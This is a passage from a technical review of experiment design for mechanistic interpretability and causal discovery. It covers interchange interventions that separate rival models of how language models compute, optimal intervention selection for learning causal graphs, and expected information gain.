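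The left-and-right-boundary candidate has no column because it makes the same prediction as the left-boundary candidate when an intervention swaps only the left variable. The two are hardly rivals, since the left-and-right-boundary candidate adds a claim about a second variable.

Wu and colleagues found each alignment with a version of distributed alignment search that also learns the size of the subspace. As a baseline, they measured IIA with a random rotation of the activations instead of the learned one.

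| Candidate | Best IIA | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The baselines differ because the swaps change the expected answer more often for some candidates than for others. Alpaca got 85% of the questions right. On a scale where each candidate's baseline is 0 and Alpaca's accuracy is 1, the mid-point candidate scores about 0.40 and the bracket candidate about 0.48, while both boundary candidates score at least 1.

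This is good evidence for the boundary models, but it doesn't show how wrong the other two are. Each candidate had its own alignment and its own random pairs, so the study never scored two candidates on the same set of separating pairs. A score of 0.72 could mean that a description is partly right, or that it is wrong but agrees with the true one on most pairs. In the adding network, a completely wrong H3 can reach 73% on a yes/no question.

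### Giving each mechanism its own answer

A task with more possible answers makes it easier to keep predictions apart. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used such a task to study how language models look up facts stated in a prompt. One of their prompts says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then asks what Tim loves. Just before answering, the model's activations at the last token must carry something that leads to "tea". Gur-Arieh and colleagues considered three possibilities:

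- Positional: the activations carry the position of the right clause, here the fourth.
- Lexical: they carry the name in the question, Tim.
- Reflexive: they carry a pointer to the answer, which the model follows to find the word "tea" in the text.

All of these candidates give the right answer on an ordinary prompt. To separate them, the experimenters use a source prompt that rearranges the facts so that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. They then copy the last token's activations from the source to the base.

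| Mechanism | What the source supplies | Predicted answer on the base |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | second clause | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | pointer to "pie" | pie |
| No effect | nothing | tea |

Distinguishing these four outcomes requires at least four possible answers in the base. Earlier studies found strong evidence for the positional mechanism, but they used lists of only two or three clauses.

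Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of up to 20 clauses. In Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the first or last clause. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms mattered more. Many of the answers that matched none of the predictions came from clauses near the predicted position, which suggests that the model represents position imprecisely in the middle of the list. The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

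They also built pairs on which the positional mechanism agreed with one of the other mechanisms. The model consistently gave the answer that both mechanisms predicted for these pairs. A study that used only such pairs would strongly support whichever of the two mechanisms it tested.

When the model answers "pie", the first set of pairs doesn't show whether the copied activations contain a pointer to the word or the answer itself. To find out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source so that Ann loves cod, which appears nowhere in the base. If the activations contained the answer, the model should say "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to. The model did not say "cod". That might have been only because it avoids words missing from the prompt, so they repeated the swap one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer. There it did say "cod", which rules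 out that explanation and supports the pointer.

### Reading more than the final answer

Some candidates predict the same final answer for every pair of inputs from the task. Asked what month comes six months after August, a model might move six steps around a circle of twelve months, or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. The first possibility is a natural guess because language models represent months in a circle. Swapping activations between two month questions can't distinguish the two candidates, since every answer is a month, and sums of 9 and 21 both mean September.

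Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, avoided this problem by copying activations from month questions into plain addition prompts such as "a+b=", which Llama 3.1 8B can answer with any number. One month after August and thirteen months after August are both September. The activations from these two questions should produce the same number if the model computes the answer's position on the circle directly, but 9 and 21 if it adds first.

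Llama produced different numbers. The swap gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The swap never produced a month. The opposite swap also worked. Copying activations from an addition prompt into a question about months, weekdays or hours gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, this was comparable to the model's accuracy without intervention.

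Changing the prompt also showed that Llama can add correctly and then fail to convert the sum into a month. On month questions that Llama got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the swap still produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions.

A second way to learn more from each intervention is to record probabilities. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, did this to locate variables in a network. They didn't compare rival high-level models, but the same measurement would help with that. They write down a short list of possible answers and record the probability $p_i$ that the network gives to each. This yields two quantities:

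$$Z = \sum_i p_i \qquad\qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{Z}$$

$Z$ is the total probability the network gives to the listed answers, and $q$ is each answer's share of that total. For example, if a network gives 0.70 to one option of a multiple-choice question and 0.05 to each of the other three, $Z$ is 0.85 and the favoured option has a $q$ of about 0.82.

One of the variables was the carry in two-digit addition. For 47 + 28, the two listed answers are 75, with the carry, and 65, without it. At one layer, swapping the carry produced the expected number in 46.3% of cases when the network answered freely, and in 71.3% when its choice was restricted to the two listed sums. The swap therefore often changed the carry but the network wrote some other number, though the two figures need different baselines. Guessing between two sums would score 50%, while a random subspace scored 26% on free answers.

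Restricting answers to the list can also make an intervention look better than it is. When Muratore and Mathis trained their method to set the carry directly, one version chose the requested sum 93.2% of the time within the list, but the two sums kept only 29% of their earlier combined probability. With another version, the figures were 77.3% and 66%. When the model could give any answer, the first version produced the requested sum 63.7% of the time and the second 75.0%. Reports of $q$ should therefore include $Z$.

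Probabilities are most useful when several mechanisms work at once, because a single answer shows only which one had the most influence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues looked at the scores for every clause and found a sharp peak where the lexical mechanism pointed, another where the reflexive mechanism pointed, and a broad bump around the predicted position. They then built a causal model that adds the three together with learned weights. This took 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of positions the mechanisms could point to, or 1.2 million in total.

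They measured the similarity between predicted and actual probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined model scored 0.95 on average. The positional mechanism alone scored about 0.76 when they modelled it as a broad bump. When they modelled it as always picking exactly one clause, which is the prevailing view, it scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every clause the same probability. However, this kind of evidence can count for or against a candidate only if the candidate predicts probabilities. One that outputs only "yes" or "no" doesn't predict whether the network should be 60% or 90% confident.

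### Inputs the network can handle

A prediction table can contain thousands of separating pairs that are useless in practice. The candidates predict what happens when the network does the task, so an input it gets wrong may test little besides the network's mistakes. Wu and colleagues used only brackets between \$2.50 and \$7.50 wide because Alpaca made too many errors outside that range. For the left-and-right-boundary model, IIA was 0.88 on questions that Alpaca answered correctly and 0.71 on those it got wrong.

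Excluding inputs that the network answers incorrectly can also exclude the most informative ones. Feucht and colleagues fitted their alignments only to questions that Llama answered correctly. These included all 66 month questions whose sum was at most 12, but only about 122 of the 222 (55%) with larger sums. When the sum is at most 12, the position on the circle and the ordinary sum are the same number, so only the questions with larger sums can distinguish the candidates.

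Muratore and Mathis avoid this filter in some experiments by taking the expected answer from the network itself. They used multiple-choice science questions and a swap meant to carry over the position of the chosen option. In 111 of 589 test pairs, the network had answered the source question wrongly. After the swap, it chose the option in the same position as that wrong answer in 85.9% of these pairs when the alignment was fitted to the network's own probabilities, and in 72.1% when it was fitted to the correct answers. This method works when a candidate specifies which answer a variable should carry over, but it can't supply an expected answer that the network never gives.

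Inputs also need to resemble the ones we care about. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the clauses of their lists. The mixture of mechanisms barely changed when the filler made the text ten times longer. With 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the lexical mechanism weakened, and almost no positional information remained for most clauses in the first half of the list. Results from short prompts without filler may therefore not apply to long documents.

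### Changing several things at once

The pair that separates H1 to H4 changes all three digits. An output of 12 fits H1, but it also fits a site that holds only $c$, because 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. The table did not show this ambiguity because that possibility was not on the list. Changing one digit at a time avoids the problem, but then we need three pairs to find out which digits the site carries.

A better choice of digits does it in one. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (2, 4, 7), the digits increase by 1, 2 and 4. Every combination of these adds up to a different total, so each possible set of digits gives a different output:

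| Digits the site carries | Output | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | – |
| $a$ | 7 | H3 |
| $b$ | 8 | – |
| $a$ and $b$ | 9 | H1 |
| $c$ | 10 | – |
| $a$ and $c$ | 11 | – |
| $b$ and $c$ | 12 | H2 |
| all three | 13 | H4 |

An output of 8, 10 or 11 would count against all four candidates more clearly than any output from the earlier pair could. This inference still assumes that the network adds whatever digits it receives.

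In language tasks, it is harder to list everything that changes between two prompts. For example, adding clauses to a list also makes the text longer, so either change could explain why the positional mechanism gets weaker. Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with filler until all the lists had the same length. The results stayed close to those without padding, so the number of clauses mattered more than the length.

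### Separate pairs for fitting and testing

If the experimenter has to learn an alignment, they have to test it on different pairs from the ones used to fit it. The search favors alignments under which the network produces the candidate's predictions, so success on the same pairs may only show that the search worked.

Wu and colleagues fitted each alignment to 20,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 others. They also ran the search on the first layer of an untrained network of the same size. Some of the alignments reached an IIA of 69%, close to the 66% that always giving the most common answer would score. This fell to 0% when they changed the prompts. On Alpaca, by contrast, an alignment fitted to the bracket from \$5.49 to \$8.49 worked just as well on the bracket from \$2.51 to \$5.51.

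A new test pair can combine questions that already appeared in the fitting pairs, which makes the test weaker. Feucht and colleagues used 3,584 pairs to fit each alignment and 512 to test it. For months, all of these pairs came from the roughly 188 questions that Llama answered correctly, so each question appeared in the fitting pairs about 38 times on average. Their swaps between months and addition are a stronger test because they fitted the alignments for the two tasks separately.

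Feucht and colleagues' weekday results show how data meant to test a model can end up being used to fit it. They expected Monday to count as 1, but the numbers they got from weekday questions were consistently 4 too high, so they then assumed that Monday counts as 5. This assumption predicted the results of the opposite swap, from addition to weekdays, reasonably well. But a different experiment with weekdays worked best when Saturday counted as 0, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. The weekday questions that revealed the shift can't also confirm it, so the opposite swap is its only real test, and the evidence is weaker for weekdays than for months.

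The pairing of bases with sources matters for testing because it determines whether the candidates disagree. It may not matter much for fitting. Muratore and Mathis tested its effect on fitting at one layer of Gemma. Shuffling the sources among the bases lowered accuracy by 0.07 points with one kind of training target and 1.34 with another. Drawing the sources from a more limited set of prompts lowered it by 5.63 points.

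Fitting a single alignment on pairs where two candidates agree, then testing both on pairs where they disagree, is unreliable for H1 and H3. The pairs on which they agree all have $b = b'$, so they can't show whether a subspace carries $b$, which is what the two candidates disagree about. This procedure keeps the search from favouring either candidate and lets each overwrite test both predictions, but the search could return a subspace with $b$ or without it, and the test result would depend on that arbitrary choice. If the experimenter can fix the site in advance, as in the adding network, no fitting is needed and every separating pair can serve as a test.

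## Choosing interventions to learn a causal graph on a budget

A prediction table helps an experimenter choose the next experiment. An experimenter on a limited budget also needs to know how many interventions the investigation will take, and whether to choose them all in advance or one at a time after each result. Researchers in causal discovery have answered these questions for a related problem, in which the experimenter knows the variables but not which ones cause which. For example, a biologist who can measure the activity of a hundred genes and suppress some of them may want to find out which genes regulate which.

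A causal graph has an arrow from X to Y if X is a direct cause of Y. Most of the theory assumes that no path of arrows leads back to where it started, which makes the graph a directed acyclic graph (DAG), and that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones.

### Graphs that fit the same observations

Suppose a study of three genes finds that their activities X, Y and Z are all correlated, but that X and Z are independent given Y. This means that among samples with the same Y, knowing X doesn't help to predict Z. Researchers usually assume that independences in the data reflect the graph and are not coincidences, an assumption called faithfulness. There is then no direct link between X and Z, and the graph has the shape X–Y–Z. Three ways of drawing the arrows fit these data:

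- X→Y→Z
- X←Y←Z
- X←Y→Z

The remaining option, X→Y←Z, doesn't fit, because it would make X and Z independent overall and dependent only among samples with the same Y. Two arrows that meet at one variable form a collider if the variables they come from have no direct link.

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences, and all the graphs equivalent to a given one make up its Markov equivalence class. Graphs belong to the same class exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders. More observational data can't separate them without further assumptions about how the variables depend on each other. Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Budgeted Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* that the size of these classes grows roughly exponentially with the number of variables, even for graphs with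 few links.

Interventions can distinguish equivalent graphs. In this field, intervening usually means randomising a variable, so that its value no longer depends on its causes. The variable still influences its effects, so a neighbour changes in response only if the arrow between them points to the neighbour.

| True graph | Responds when Y is random | Responds when X is random |
|---|---|---|
| X→Y→Z | Z | Y and Z |
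| X←Y←Z | X | neither |
| X←Y→Z | X and Z | neither |

Randomising Y separates all three graphs. Randomising X identifies the graph only if Y responds; otherwise two graphs remain. If Y does respond, then X→Y, and the other arrow must be Y→Z, because Y←Z would make Y a collider, which the observations have already excluded. Deductions like this one, called Meek rules, let an experiment orient links that don't involve the randomised variable.

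### How many experiments the worst case takes

In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2012, first presented in 2005), Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines worked out how many experiments are enough to find any graph on $N$ variables. They assumed no loops, no hidden common causes, no sample selection bias, and enough data to know exactly which independences hold in each experiment.

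What we learn about two variables, X and Y, from an experiment depends on which of them we randomise. If we randomise only X, we learn whether X directly causes Y. If we randomise neither, we learn whether they have a direct link, and if we randomise both, we learn nothing about that link. If we randomise only X and find no direct effect on Y, the arrow may point from Y to X, or there may be no arrow. We can find out which by randomising only Y in another experiment, or by observing the two without randomising either.

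If each experiment can randomise only one variable, $N-1$ experiments always suffice. In the worst case they are also necessary, even if the experimenter chooses each one after seeing the previous results.

Randomising many variables at once takes far fewer experiments. With eight variables, for example, one can number them from 000 to 111 in binary. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the next does the same for the middle digit, and another for the last digit. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so every pair has an experiment that randomises exactly one of the two. Variable 111 is random in all three experiments, so its pairs still need another test, and a round of passive observation provides it. That makes four experiments instead of seven. For $N$ variables, the number that is sufficient, and in the worst case necessary, is

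$$\lfloor \log_2 N \rfloor + 1$$

For 1,000 variables this is 10 experiments, compared with 999 that randomise one variable each. If an experiment can randomise at most $k$ variables, with $k$ less than half of $N$, the number is

$$\left(\frac{N}{k} - 1\right) + \frac{N}{2k}\log_2 k$$

rounded up if necessary. With 16 variables, an experimenter who can randomise four at a time needs seven experiments. They would need 15 if they could randomise only one at a time, and five if there were no limit.

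These worst cases come from graphs in which every variable is directly linked to every other. Most real graphs are sparser, and passive observation often reveals the direction of some of their links before any experiment.

### Choosing targets after an observational study

Hauser and Bühlmann (2012), in *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data*, start from the equivalence class and choose interventions to suit it. One of their strategies randomises a single variable at a time. It picks the variable $v$ that leaves the fewest links without a direction in the worst case:

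$$v = \arg\min_{v'} \max_{D}\; \xi\big(\mathcal{E}_{v'}(D)\big)$$

Here $D$ ranges over the graphs that are still possible, $\mathcal{E}_{v'}(D)$ is what we would know after randomising $v'$ if $D$ were true, and $\xi$ counts the links whose direction would still be unknown. On X–Y–Z, randomising Y always reveals the direction of both links, while randomising X can leave one unknown, so the strategy picks Y.

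The other strategy can randomise any number of variables together. It replaces $\xi$ with the size of the largest clique, which is the largest group of variables where every pair is joined by a link of unknown direction. Hauser and Bühlmann proved Eberhardt's conjecture that shrinking this clique as fast as possible guarantees the full graph in the fewest possible experiments. Each experiment can at best split a clique in half, so a clique of eight takes three experiments. Both strategies find their targets without listing every graph in the class, which would be infeasible for a large class.

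An experimenter whose budget is too small for the full graph may prefer to learn as much as possible on average. Ghassami and colleagues allow $k$ experiments that randomise one variable each, and they choose all $k$ in advance so that a laboratory can run them in parallel. They treat every graph $G$ in the class $\mathcal{G}$ as equally likely and look for the set of targets $I$ with the highest expected number of newly oriented links:

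$$\mathcal{D}(I) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{G \in \mathcal{G}} D(I, G)$$

where $D(I, G)$ is the number of links that the experiments would orient if $G$ were the true graph. On X–Y–Z, randomising Y always orients both links, so it scores 2. Randomising X orients both for one of the graphs and one for each of the other two, so it scores 4/3.

The number of possible sets of targets grows very quickly, so Ghassami and colleagues use a greedy method: pick the variable that adds most to $\mathcal{D}$, then the one that adds most to what is already there, and so on. This works well because $\mathcal{D}$ is submodular, which means that an intervention never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it:

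$$\mathcal{D}(I_1 \cup \{v\}) - \mathcal{D}(I_1) \;\ge\; \mathcal{D}(I_2 \cup \{v\}) - \mathcal{D}(I_2) \quad\text{whenever } I_1 \subseteq I_2$$

To prove this, they show that two sets of interventions together orient exactly the links that at least one of them would orient alone. Combining the sets allows no new deductions, so earlier interventions can affect what a new one adds only by already orienting some of the same links. For example, X is worth 4/3 as the first target but nothing after Y.

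Because the score is submodular, the greedy set achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score. At any point, adding all $k$ targets of the best possible set would bring us at least up to that set's score. Submodularity implies that at least one of those targets, added alone, closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap, and the greedy choice is at least as good. After $k$ choices, the gap is therefore at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of its original size, which is less than $1/e$. *ABCD-Strategy* (2019) proves a guarantee of this kind for greedy designs that maximise expected information instead of counting links.

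The greedy method did much better than 63% in practice. With two interventions on 100 random graphs of 10 variables, it oriented 90% of the links, while the best set, found by trying them all, oriented 91.6%. The greedy method took 216 seconds, and the full search took over 6,000. On random graphs of 20 variables, three interventions oriented more than 90% of the links. On five gene networks of 100 genes each, five interventions oriented at least 65% of the links that observation had left unoriented.

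A simpler rule that picks the variables with the most undirected links did worse than picking at random on the random graphs. This may be because variables with many links are often linked to each other, so interventions on them orient many of the same links.

### Checking a graph and finding one

Checking a proposed causal graph may take far fewer interventions than finding the graph from scratch. *Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (Choo, Shiragur and Bhattacharyya, 2022) compares the two tasks. In both, the experimenter knows the graph's equivalence class and learns the exact result of every intervention. To verify a proposed graph, the experimenter has to rule out every other graph in the class.

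The difference is large on a chain of 15 variables without colliders. Every arrow points away from one origin variable, and any of the 15 could be the origin, so there are 15 possible graphs.

- To check a proposed origin, randomise it. If all its neighbours respond, it is the origin and the other arrows follow, so one intervention is enough.
- To find an unknown origin, randomise the middle variable. If only the neighbour on the right responds, the origin is one of the seven variables on the left. Two more interventions, each in the middle of what remains, reduce seven possibilities to three and then to one.
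- To guarantee an answer with interventions fixed in advance, we need seven. Two graphs whose origins are next to each other differ only in the arrow between those two variables, and only randomising one of the two reveals it. The list must therefore include at least one variable from every neighbouring pair.

On this chain, adaptive design reduces the number of interventions from seven to three, and a correct guess about the graph reduces it to one.

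For general graphs, Choo and colleagues found that the number of interventions needed to verify a graph depends on its covered edges. An arrow is a covered edge if the variables at its two ends have the same direct causes, apart from each other. Reversing a covered edge gives another graph in the same class, so verifying the graph requires testing every covered edge. They proved that testing them all is also enough. With single-variable interventions, the number needed is therefore the size of the smallest set of variables that includes at least one end of every covered edge. In the chain, the only covered edges are the arrows that leave the origin. Two graphs from the same class can need different numbers of interventions, and in one of their examples the number ranges from three to four.

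No search can guarantee fewer interventions than verification takes, because finding the graph also rules out all the others. Choo and colleagues give an adaptive search that needs at most on the order of $\log n$ times as many interventions as verification, where $n$ is the number of variables. It repeatedly randomises variables that split the unresolved part of the graph into smaller pieces, as in the chain. A chain also shows that no method can improve on this factor in general.

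The gap between checking arrows and finding them can be wider when only some of the arrows matter. *Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (2023) extends both tasks to a chosen set of arrows and includes graphs where checking those arrows takes one intervention but finding them takes many.

### Graphs with loops and hidden causes

Feedback loops change what observation can show. Sharifian, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash (2025), in *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models*, study systems in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise, and at most one of the noise terms follows a normal distribution. If there are no loops, observation alone is enough to identify the whole graph. But consider a loop of three variables:

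$$x_1 = a x_3 + e_1 \qquad x_2 = b x_1 + e_2 \qquad x_3 = c x_2 + e_3$$

We can rewrite the equation for $x_2$ as $x_1 = (x_2 - e_2)/b$, which makes $x_2$ look like a cause of $x_1$. Rewriting all three equations this way gives a loop that runs in the opposite direction and fits the same data. Randomising $x_1$ shows which equation determines it, and therefore which way the loop runs.

In a larger system, observation recovers the equations but not always which variable each one determines, and every consistent assignment is a possible graph. Randomising a variable reveals its equation and rules out every graph that assigns it a different one. Sharifian and colleagues choose the variable that should rule out the most graphs. If $N$ graphs remain and a share $p_i$ of them predicts outcome $i$, the expected number ruled out is

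$$N \sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)$$

They proved that repeating this choice after every result rules out, on average, at least $1 - 1/e$ times as many graphs as the best adaptive plan with the same number of interventions. In simulations, this method also beat picking variables at random or by their number of links. It came close to a lower bound, the smallest number of variables whose removal would break every loop.

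Loops can also occur together with hidden common causes. For example, greenhouse gas emissions warm the climate, which thaws permafrost and releases more greenhouse gas, while other environmental factors may affect both the warming and the thaw. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph*, give a design for such systems that works in four stages:

1. Find which variables influence which others, directly or indirectly, and group those that lie on loops together.
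2. Find the direct arrows.
3. Use independence tests to find hidden common causes of variables with no direct arrow between them.
4. Find hidden common causes of variables with an arrow in one direction, by comparing what happens when one variable takes a value naturally with what happens when an experimenter sets it to that value.

If X affects Y and the two have no common cause, Y behaves the same whether we observe X at some value or set X to that value. A hidden common cause can make Y behave differently in the two cases. The design can't detect a hidden common cause of two variables that each directly affect the other. The number and size of its experiments for finding the direct arrows, and for finding the hidden causes in stage 3, are within logarithmic factors of the worst-case minimum. Xu and Zhang also prove that a graph with both loops and hidden causes can require more and larger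 experiments than a graph with only loops.

### Learning from noisy samples

Most of these results assume the experimenter simply learns the outcome of an intervention. In practice, the experimenter has to estimate it from samples, and so has to decide how many to collect for each intervention.

*DODO* (Gregorini, Boldrini and Valerio, 2025) splits the samples evenly. Given a budget of $B$ samples and $N$ variables, it collects $B/(N+1)$ samples, rounded down, without intervening, and the same number while setting each variable in turn. It sets each variable to twice the largest average size that any variable had without intervention, so that the intervention stands out from normal variation. A statistical test then identifies which other variables changed, and a second test removes links that appear to be only indirect.

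They tested DODO on simulated linear systems with 5, 10 or 20 variables and budgets of 100 to 1,000 samples, with 900 runs per setting. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 if the algorithm finds every true link and no false ones. In the hardest setting, DODO reached almost 1, while the best method that used only observation levelled off at about 0.7. DODO did poorly when the budget was very small. With 20 variables and 100 samples, for example, it had only four samples per intervention.

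Gregorini and colleagues didn't compare DODO with any other method that intervenes. Their results show that intervening helps, but they don't show whether choosing the targets helps, because DODO treats every variable alike.

*FOCUS* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) tests the value of choosing interventions. Its method starts with no data and collects one sample at a time from a linear system with normally distributed noise. Before each sample, it chooses between observing passively and setting one variable to a particular value. It stops when it has a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ of returning the correct graph with every arrow's strength accurate to within $\epsilon$.

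They first prove a limit on how fast any method can do this. The expected number of samples is at least

$$\frac{(1 - 2\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}{C} \qquad\text{with}\qquad C = \max_{\alpha}\, \min_{\lambda} \sum_a \alpha_a\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_a \,\|\, P_a^{\lambda}\big)$$

Here $\alpha_a$ is the share of samples taken under intervention $a$, and $\lambda$ ranges over the rival models, which have a different graph or an arrow strength that differs by at least $2\epsilon$. $P_a$ and $P_a^{\lambda}$ are the distributions of the data under the true model and the rival, and KL measures how easy it is to tell them apart. $C$ is the rate at which evidence accumulates, under the best possible plan, against the rival that is hardest to rule out. Lowering the allowed chance of error from 10% to 1% multiplies the minimum by about 2.6.

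An experimenter doesn't know the true model, so FOCUS works with its current estimate. It repeatedly finds the rival hardest to tell apart from that estimate and shifts future samples towards the interventions that best separate the two. It also keeps sampling every intervention in case the estimate is wrong. As $\delta$ shrinks, the expected number of samples grows at the same logarithmic rate as the minimum, though it can be larger by a factor that depends on the system. The guarantee assumes that limits on the noise and arrow strengths are known, and that some difficult optimisation problems are solved exactly.

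Xu and Zhang also prove that it is enough to consider the highest and lowest values allowed for each variable. In a linear system, if two models disagree about the effect of $x_j$ on another variable, their predictions differ in proportion to the value of $x_j$. A value of larger magnitude makes the difference easier to see without adding noise.

In simulations of very small systems (five to seven variables), repeated 1,000 times per setting, FOCUS improved slightly more slowly than three other methods at first but soon became more accurate. One of those methods analysed its data in the same way but chose interventions at random, so FOCUS's advantage over it came from the choice of interventions.

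### What carries over to neural networks

In a neural network, by contrast, we know how the units are connected but not which high-level variables the network computes or which of its parts carry them. The weights show which units feed into which, and there are no loops because information flows only forwards when a transformer processes an input.

Even a method that recovers every arrow in a causal graph often can't tell rival models apart. For example, in both accounts of how a language model adds six months to August, the month and the number of steps determine an intermediate value, which determines the answer. The accounts differ only in whether that value is a position on a circle or the number 14.

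Methods based on conditional independence can also fail because the units of a network are deterministic. Suppose X, Y and Z are three units in a row, and each copies the one before. Once we know Z, we know Y exactly, so X can't help to predict it. X and Y are therefore independent given Z, as is every other pair given the remaining unit. A method that removes a link whenever it finds such an independence would remove all of them, including the two real ones. This violates faithfulness, so the usual way of finding the equivalence class fails. Interventions still work, because overwriting Y changes Z but not X.

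Determinism is also an advantage. The theory of Choo and colleagues assumes that an experimenter learns the exact result of each intervention, which is rarely true in biology. In a neural network, repeating an interchange intervention on the same pair of inputs gives the same output probabilities, apart from small rounding effects. The experimenter therefore doesn't need the repeated samples that DODO needs for each intervention, but still needs many pairs of inputs.

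The practical constraints also differ. A biologist may be unable to suppress several genes at once, which is why Ghassami and colleagues limit each experiment to one variable. In a network, we can set almost any part to almost any state, and overwriting a thousand units takes about as long as overwriting one. Each test needs one forward pass (a single run of the network), plus another if we haven't stored the source's activations. Limiting the number of units per experiment therefore matters much less than limiting the number of runs or the time people spend judging outputs. Adaptive design also adds little delay when each result arrives within seconds, whereas a biologist may have good reason to run all the experiments in parallel.

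Most theory about learning graphs is about which variable to randomise, because randomising a variable orients its links whatever values it takes. In a neural network, the value we set matters as much as which variable we change. In the adding network, changing the source from (4, 5, 6) to (4, 5, 9) was enough to separate H1 from H2. Xu and Zhang's result about extreme values probably doesn't help us choose between such sources, because it depends on the system being linear. An extreme activation might also have no meaning under any of the candidates. We can still look for the source on which the closest rivals' predictions differ most.

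The formula that Sharifian and colleagues use for loops also works here, because it requires only that each candidate predict a definite outcome. If exactly one of H1 to H4 is true and all four are equally likely, the three sources from the prediction table compare as follows.

| Source | Predictions of H1, H2, H3, H4 | Expected number ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 12, 12, 9, 15 | 2.5 |
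| (4, 5, 9) | 12, 15, 9, 18 | 3 |
| (4, 2, 3) | 9, 6, 9, 9 | 1.5 |

The argument for greedy selection also applies to neural networks. A set of experiments separates two candidates exactly when at least one experiment in the set does, just as a set of interventions on a graph orients a link exactly when at least one of the interventions does. Choosing $k$ experiments greedily in advance therefore separates at least 63% as many pairs of candidates as the best $k$ would.

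Verification is harder to carry over to neural networks. Someone who verifies a causal graph knows every alternative, because the equivalence class contains all the graphs that fit the observations. Nobody has a complete list of alternative high-level models for a network, so an experiment that rules out H2, H3 and H4 doesn't verify H1.

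## Choosing the experiment expected to be most informative

Candidates often aren't equally plausible, but counting how many an experiment is expected to rule out treats them as if they were. For example, a network that reads from left to right is more likely to start by adding the first two digits than the last two. Expected information gain, which Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 as a measure of an experiment's worth, accounts for these differences. It also works when candidates predict only the probability of each answer.

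### The value of an answer in bits

Give each candidate $i$ a weight $w_i$, the probability that it is the true one, so that the weights add up to 1. The weights before the experiment are the prior. Entropy measures how uncertain they leave us:

$$H(w) = -\sum_i w_i \log_2 w_i$$

The unit is the bit. Two equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, and a single certain candidate has 0. The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

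$$\mathrm{EIG} = H(w) - \sum_y p(y)\, H(w \mid y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability of the answer $y$.

This becomes much simpler if every candidate makes a definite prediction. Then $p(y)$ is the total weight of the candidates that predict $y$. When $y$ occurs, the others drop to zero and each survivor's weight rises from $w_i$ to $w_i/p(y)$. Putting these new weights into the entropy formula and averaging over the answers gives

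$$\sum_y p(y)\, H(w \mid y) = -\sum_i w_i \log_2 w_i + \sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

The first term on the right is $H(w)$, which cancels, and what remains is

$$\mathrm{EIG} = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

The expected gain is therefore the entropy of the split produced by grouping the candidates by predicted answer. For the adding network with base (1, 2, 3) and equal weights on H1 to H4, the three sources from the prediction table compare as follows. In the yes/no version, the network outputs only whether the sum is at least 14.

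| Source | Split by sum | Bits | Split by yes/no | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | H1 and H2; H3; H4 | 1.5 | H1, H2 and H3; H4 | 0.81 |
| (4, 5, 9) | all four apart | 2 | H1 and H3; H2 and H4 | 1 |
| (4, 2, 3) | H1, H3 and H4; H2 | 0.81 | all say no | 0 |

Suppose we run the first source and the network outputs 12. H1 and H2 now have a weight of ½ each, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. An output of 9 or 15 would have left one candidate and no uncertainty. The network is as likely to output 12 as it is to output either 9 or 15, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, and the expected gain is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits.

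If the answers are noisy, we also have to subtract the uncertainty that would remain about the answer even if we knew the true candidate. If the yes/no network's answer differs from the true candidate's prediction 10% of the time, that uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the source (4, 5, 9) is expected to provide 0.53 bits instead of 1. A "yes" raises H2 and H4 to 0.45 each and lowers H1 and H3 to 0.05 each. It doesn't eliminate any candidate, so the experimenter needs more trials.

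Experiments also differ in the resources they use. Khanzadeh and colleagues borrow a rule from Bayesian design that picks the experiment with the most expected information relative to the resources it uses. Suppose we have already stored the activations for (4, 5, 6), so using it as the source takes one run of the network, while using (4, 5, 9) takes two. The rule picks (4, 5, 6), which gives 1.5 bits per run, over (4, 5, 9), which gives 1. But half the time (4, 5, 6) leaves H1 and H2 tied, and separating them with (4, 5, 9) takes two more runs. The rule doesn't count these runs because it scores only the next experiment. Starting with (4, 5, 6) therefore takes two runs on average, the same as starting with (4, 5, 9).

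### Designs for comparing scientific models

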